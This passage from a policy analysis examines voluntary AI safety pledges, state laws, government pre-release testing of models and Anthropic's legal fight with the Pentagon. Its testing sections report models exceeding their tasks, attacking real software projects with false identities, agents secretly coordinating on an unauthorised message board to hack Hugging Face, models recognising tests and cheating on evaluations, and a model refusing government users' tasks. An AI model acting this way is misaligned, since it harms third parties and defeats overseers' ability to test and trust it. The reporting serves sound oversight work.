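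The Accord's signatories agreed to no penalties or deadlines, named no auditor, and did not promise to publish audit findings. The reports go to each company's own board, although one stated aim of the Accord is to increase public confidence in AI.

| | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 by July 2024 | 16, later 20 | 6 |
| Outside check | Outsiders help test models | Companies explain what part outsiders play, if any | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires |
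| Publication | Reports on models | A safety framework and how the company applies it | None |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None at signing |
| Duty to stop | None | If the company can't keep risks below its own thresholds | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

Some signatories had little to change. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already had internal safety teams. OpenAI's board had also included an independent safety committee since 2024. Hiring an outside auditor is probably the larger step for most of the six.

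Officials from Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December the companies must form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. The White House named no auditor when it announced the dates, and it set no deadline for reporting results.

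The dates make the Accord easier to check, because from 1 January anyone can ask a signatory who its auditor is. The promise about the board committees is weaker, because a company whose committee never met could still claim that it had aimed to hold a meeting. The former CFIUS official wants firmer verbs in such texts for this reason.

### What an auditor could establish

An auditor under the Accord will assess whether a company's controls operate as intended. A company could therefore pass with weak controls that work as designed, just as a chemical plant certified under Responsible Care could follow all its procedures and still pollute. The minimum standards due in January might prevent this, but the signatories are to set standards among themselves, and they must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

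It is also unclear who would audit the auditors, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule requiring accredited auditors. The question is still fair, because each company will hire its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This could help safety work, because a company can adopt a costly safeguard more easily if its rivals adopt it too. However, Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A voluntary pledge doesn't protect companies from such suits, but a law requiring common standards could.

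Breaking a pledge carries some legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. A developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might well face a case. A case over the 2023 promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" would be much harder to bring, since almost any company with such a team could say it had done this. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's task force, so he may be reluctant to accuse a company of breaking an accord that the task force is putting into practice.

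### How well companies kept the earlier pledges

Wang and colleagues found an average score of 53 percent for the 2023 commitments, with companies ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. Two researchers separately gave each company a point for every one of the 30 indicators that its published documents met. They agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team then settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

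Every company published something about its models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Companies scored 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but this figure is inflated because half of them made no models that produce either and still received all four points. Those four points make up 13 percent of the total, as much as Apple's entire score.

The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft satisfied only two of the three indicators. These scores are much better evidence of secrecy than of poor security. Companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, and describing their defences in detail can help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they also hadn't promised to publish what they did. Meta had less reason to protect its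 weights, because it was giving away those of its main models.

All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government information that wasn't already public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and they got it because each had signed a separate agreement that let the institute examine its models, not because of the general pledge.

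The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues think the first group's usual business practices probably matched the commitments better to begin with. The gap doesn't show that signing early improved their conduct.

The closest comparable study of the Seoul commitments comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In 2025 its researchers graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. Few companies had quantified the risk they would accept or specified clearly when they would pause development, although intolerable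 risk and the duty to stop were central to the Seoul text.

SaferAI judged what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. Its criteria were also stricter than the pledge, so its scores don't measure compliance and can't be compared with those for the 2023 commitments.

The Seoul commitments may still have had more effect than the other two pledges. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a framework of this kind before the summit, and by the end of 2025, 12 companies had. Some of the other nine might have written one anyway to satisfy customers or regulators. But the deadline and the duty to publish made it obvious which of the 20 signatories had not produced a framework, and several still had not.

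### How a company takes a promise back

A company can change a safety framework it wrote for itself. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic would now consider holding back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

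Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that governments had been slow to act and that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some of the strongest security measures were also impossible for one company to achieve alone. In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

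Chris Painter of METR, a research group that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The new condition also leaves Anthropic free to continue in a close race, which is when developers are most tempted to neglect safety.

Anthropic's main argument is somewhat persuasive, although the economic model described at the start suggests that a pause by one company might still slow its rivals a little. The cost of keeping the promise, K, had risen as competition grew, and no government had offered a reward for keeping it or threatened a penalty for dropping it.

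Anthropic received credit for a promise for more than two years, then dropped it before ever having to pause. But it announced the change openly and accepted the criticism, which is better than leaving in place a promise it no longer meant to honour.

It is debatable whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds. Anthropic sets those thresholds itself, and the governments that announced the commitments never created a procedure for deciding whether a company has broken them. A company can therefore change what its pledge requires without formally withdrawing from it.

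### How promises became law

The 2023 commitments led to short-lived binding federal rules. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The order required developers to report their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, under which the government reviews the most advanced models before their release. Participation is voluntary for developers, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

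State laws are harder to cancel. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. Legislators noted in the statute that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. This is good evidence that a pledge can make a law easier to pass, because once several companies had written frameworks, others could hardly object that writing one was impossible.

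Under SB 53, a developer could still drop a promise to pause, because it may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But it must follow whatever version is in force, which no company had to do under the Seoul commitments.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois went further in 2026, when its lawmakers passed SB 315 to make the developers of the largest models more transparent and accountable, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Crowell & Moring list safety audits among the bill's requirements. The six companies promised audits in the Accord only after Illinois lawmakers had passed the bill. California has since adopted laws that set up a process for validating AI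 auditors, which would help answer Desai's question.

Pledges may also limit what a later law contains. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, was much closer to what companies had already promised. The pledges may not explain the difference, because Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

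### Whether the Accord displaced a federal law

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump and the companies signed the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz blocked the bill, as any senator can under this procedure. Belmore (2026) cites Warner's office for this account in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

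The evidence mostly suggests that the Accord did not displace the bill, despite the timing. The bill would have struggled whenever it was introduced, because Republicans led the Senate and Warner's co-sponsors were both fellow Democrats. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* names them as Brian Schatz and Andy Kim.

A bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had failed in the same way two weeks earlier, before the Accord existed. It would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, and his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better first and feared that an open-ended rule would affect search engines and medical software, reasons unrelated to voluntary pledges.

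Talks on a broader bill were also in trouble before the ceremony. Senate negotiators from both parties had considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. But Trump suggested on 14 September that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Early on 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. The administration's dislike of regulation probably explains both the stalled talks and the Accord.

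The Accord could still delay a law. Its signatories accepted only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. European carmakers gained about ten years without a binding emissions limit after making a similar promise. If members of Congress start to cite the Accord as a reason to wait, that will be much better evidence that it is displacing legislation than the events of one day in September.

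Supporters of regulation can also use the Accord. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Like the Accord, it relies on outside assessment, so the signatories would find it awkward to oppose the whole idea. The bill would add much of what the Accord lacks. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new official would license the assessors, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Companies that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

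A federal law could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. The Senate negotiators discussed blocking states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, said a draft by Obernolte and Trahan "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Washington Examiner disputes part of this, reporting that the draft would leave laws such as Illinois's in place. But if Congress copied the Accord's four layers into a statute and cancelled the state laws in exchange, companies would no longer be bound by California's and New York's requirements to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state.

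A company's attitude to a law that would make its pledge binding is better evidence of its intentions than its signature on the pledge. A signatory that already plans to hire a serious auditor would lose little from a law that requires one, and would gain if the law made its competitors do the same, while one that plans to do as little as possible would want the pledge to stay voluntary. This evidence is imperfect because an honest company may object to a particular bill for other reasons, such as the power it would give officials to suspend development.

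## Giving government testers access to models

A developer that lets a government institute test its models takes a bigger risk than one that only signs a pledge, because the institute may find something the developer would rather keep private. Most testing agreements let the institute test models before their release, which is known as pre-deployment testing.

### How a testing agreement works

The US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding, which aren't legally binding, as Jackson noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Testing under such an agreement goes roughly like this:

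1. The developer grants access. Under the 2024 memoranda, the institute would receive major new models both before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.
2. The developer supplies a version of the model, which may not be the final one. UK AISI, for example, has tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5.
3. The developer often weakens or removes the safeguards that make the public version refuse dangerous requests, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got past them.
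4. The testers set the model tasks, such as finding security flaws, for as long as they have access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced three more agreements in May 2026, sets no minimum period.
5. The testers report to the developer and may suggest improvements. In the United States, experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.
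6. The developer decides whether to release the model, and with which safeguards.

OpenAI made that last decision for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that the model had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and that OpenAI set out the safeguards such a model needs. UK AISI tested Astra before the release, but OpenAI didn't need its approval.

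### What survived a change of government

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. Later that year they published joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The US institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

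In June 2025 Donald Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from the institute's name and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes a new mission of making American AI more competitive and guarding against foreign threats, such as hidden backdoors in rivals' models.

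Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI continued largely the same testing, assessing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI test their models, and CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Anthropic's agreement is a good example of a bounded one, because Anthropic kept it while fighting the US government in court over military use of its models.

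The access probably survived because the new administration had its own uses for it, but the public soon learned much less from it. In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect. They also had CAISI take down the announcement of the May agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

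CAISI's leadership was unstable too. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because officials were uneasy about his ties to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months. By November the centre had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The centre had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials.

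In August the White House finished a separate voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). It did not publish the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A non-profit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the government then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

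There are reasons for some secrecy. Detailed results could help attackers, and security agencies may understand the threats better than a small civilian office. Some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. But while its results stay secret, nobody outside the government can judge whether its evaluations led a developer to change anything.

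### What the British testers found

UK AISI also depends on voluntary arrangements. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's. IFP wants $84 million for CAISI, which would roughly match UK AISI's budget.

The most direct benefit of testing is that developers can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits UK AISI with helping companies do this before many people use their systems. But the government is praising its own institute, and outsiders can rarely confirm such fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI said that the US government's CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for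 its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found these flaws after its release, so continued access matters too.

Most of UK AISI's published results concern what models can do. In April 2026 it tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, using short challenges to find a hidden piece of data and long simulated attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement over earlier models on the simulated attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active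 defenders, so a well-protected company might be much harder to break into.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well, finishing the same exercise in 2 of 10 attempts. It scored 71.4 percent on a set of expert tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These figures are too uncertain to rank the two models. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent.

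The trend across many models is more informative. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that hacking capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Tracking the trend gives governments some warning of future capabilities, whether or not it delays any particular release.

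UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, measured how often the model went outside its task in a simulation to attack a software supply chain, meaning that it tried to tamper with software other people rely on. With OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, a pre-release version completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

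OpenAI's own test gave the opposite impression. It measured how often a model exceeds its assigned scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48.2 percent of the time without its usual safeguards and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. Both results may be correct, since the tests used different situations. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted unfavourable findings by independent testers, which appeared only in the longer accompanying technical document. Socket sells software security, so it has an interest in the subject, but anyone can compare the two documents.

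### An accident during testing

In December 2025 the British government reported that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour. That changed in July 2026, during a routine test that compared an old simulated network with a new one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. The testers had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the models access to the open internet so they could download tools.

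In 10 of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of these actions caused real harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

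These figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of its 35. They don't give a reliable rate for either model, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. The testers had also misconfigured some tasks, so the model wrongly treated them as impossible to complete within the rules. They had no system for watching the runs live, and they hadn't reconsidered open internet access as models became more capable. They noticed the incident three days after the behaviour began and contained it within about an hour.

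UK AISI has since tightened its network controls, and it planned an outside review by METR. The incident gives developers a fair reason to ask how well a testing body protects itself, because a model without its filters is more dangerous than the version on sale. The incident also produced one of the programme's most useful findings. UK AISI had never seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It published this even though the report embarrassed the institute and a company whose cooperation it needs.

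### Access that depends on consent

Testers need the developer's permission, and the developer's own government can interfere. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request.

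In the clearest documented case, Anthropic didn't give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. UK AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model.

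The US administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In the meantime, Britain had no enforceable right of access. Testers can examine a model without permission once anyone can download its weights, but by then it is too late to warn anyone before its release.

Time is another constraint. If a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of runs, ten runs have only an 18 percent chance of revealing it, and testers need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance. Repeating long tasks that many times is expensive. UK AISI has found that agents often look more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so a test that is short or uses little computing power can underestimate a model.

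A model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name, despite attempts to prevent this. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. More testing time would help only partly, because testers also need to see how the model behaves in ordinary use.

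### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who worked inside a company could watch ordinary use. Dario Amodei proposed such embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to the proposal without waiting for others. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

METR's investigation of an accident at OpenAI shows how much investigators can learn from inside access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face could see that somebody had attacked it, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They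 seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation scored them, and less in stealing the answers.

The remedy depends on why the agents acted as they did. If their only aim had been to get the answers, better protection for the answers might have been enough. According to noze, OpenAI later built its test of impossible tasks around the mechanism that METR had reconstructed. Astra scored zero on that test, but it went out of bounds far more often than its predecessor in UK AISI's simulation. OpenAI may have fixed the problem METR described without fixing the wider tendency behind it, which is a good reason to have more than one tester.

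METR arrived after the damage was done. An embedded evaluator might have noticed the message board while the agents were still using it, but only with permission to read their messages. As a simpler example, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that a test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss a serious mistake along the way.

The pledges still leave the companies in control. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Amodei and Altman had been promoting independent evaluation firms, but that AI companies could limit the evaluators' access or go without their evaluations. An embedded evaluator, like an auditor hired by a company, may also become lenient. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside large banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that examiners there could be too deferential.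 It would help if evaluators had a fixed term, the right to publish without the company's approval, and pay that the company can't cut off.

UK AISI already does some related work, testing the internal monitors that frontier developers use to catch misbehaving models. A government body is more independent of a company than a firm the company hires, but less independent than it seems if its access depends on the company's goodwill. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology non-profit, asked in the same Associated Press report what role would remain for government testers if companies set up or hired their own evaluators. One answer is that somebody has to check those evaluators, and a government institute that tests many companies' models can compare the models with one another.

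### Whether the access is worth the endorsement

Critics say these agreements lend a government's name to releases it can't stop. That criticism is fair when test results are kept secret. If CAISI tests a model and publishes nothing, the developer can still mention the test, and customers will assume it went well. In the terms used earlier, the developer gets F, the reward for taking part, while D, the expected penalty for a bad result, stays low because the public never learns the result.

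Published test results are much harder to dismiss. UK AISI's findings on Astra contradicted the favourable impression OpenAI's launch announcement gave, and the company couldn't use them as an endorsement. The findings also gave researchers a specific problem to work on. Testing can influence governments too. According to Tom's Hardware, Mythos was the reason the White House considered a compulsory pre-release review in May 2026, although the order Trump signed in June made reviews voluntary.

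OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role and increase its funding. The company may want serious testing, or it may prefer a friendly civilian office to security agencies that could delay its products. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that an overzealous process would slow deployment no matter who ran it. Letting the government block releases would make testing more consequential, but it would also give companies a strong reason to hide problems from the testers. Officials could also misuse that power, as the Cato Institute fears.

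Even without that power, governments could publish a one-page summary on the day of each release, stating which version they tested, how many days they had, which safeguards were off, the main results and any changes the developer made in response. UK AISI published its findings on Astra on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, and many customers will have chosen the model by then. UK AISI's reports show that testers can give headline numbers without describing how to carry out an attack. A developer that wants to advertise a government test should have to accept publication of the summary.

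## Military contracts that limit how a model may be used

A developer that lends a model to government testers can refuse to lend them the next one, but it has much less control once a military customer has bought a model and installed it on a classified network. The contract may forbid certain uses, but the developer can rarely see whether the customer obeys. In 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon after a disagreement over two such limits.

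### How the talks broke down

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the case.

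Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations. But its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger at first, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while they were in force.

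In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to compromise.

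Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

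Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The company received formal notices under two statutes on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

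### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and filed both cases on 9 March. Lin heard the broader one in San Francisco. The other went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on its contract terms. Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that it couldn't, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers argued that a future version might arrive already sabotaged. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides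 when to install it.

She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. The two limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. In his memorandum, Michael counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. He had assessed that risk while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

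Lin struck down the designation and permanently blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had already conceded that no statute authorised an order that broad. Her ruling still allows the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary, lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

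On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The statute in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers suppliers that might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took this to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after installation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

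Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, feared that a model with trained-in limits could stop working when soldiers needed it. MeriTalk reports that he cited tasks Claude had refused to do for government users and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. He rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. He also thought the Pentagon had given the company enough notice and a fair chance to respond.

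The different statutes explain much of the disagreement, but the judges also saw the facts differently. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training.

The evidence for Katsas's view looks thin. The refusals that the Pentagon cited in California affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The Pentagon also complained there that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to that use.

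His worry is still reasonable in principle, because Anthropic shapes its models' behaviour through training and the Pentagon's tests could miss a rare failure. But any developer's model might fail this way, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody fully understands.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, and hadn't meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Her reading seems better, because almost every software supplier arranges or controls its product in some way, and the majority's definition would therefore cover nearly all of them.

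Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

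For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. Even specialists were confused. After the ruling, lawyers writing on Mondaq told contractors that the designation was no longer in effect, although the second designation still was.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The extracts it published allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced new wording in early March that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data the government has bought.

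The limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon adds little to the department's existing rules. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. OpenAI said the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing. If a court disagreed, the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. The contract's wording on surveillance is stronger, although much depends on the meaning of "intentional".

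Other developers that sell AI services to the department face the same demand, because Hegseth's January order covers every such contract. His threats also make it hard to tell whether a developer that accepts "all lawful uses" agrees with the principle or fears being treated as Anthropic was.

In practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what "lawful" means. Courts seldom get the chance, because people who don't know that the government is watching them can't easily sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't show that they were likely to be monitored. The law also permits more than many people expect. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought phone location data, some of it from Americans, and that it didn't think it needed a warrant to search the data.

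OpenAI may be able to see more of how its models are used than Anthropic could. It said it would run its models from the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. Outsiders can't tell how much classified use those staff see. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", but OpenAI was a rival that had just signed a deal with the customer Anthropic had lost.

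### Who should decide

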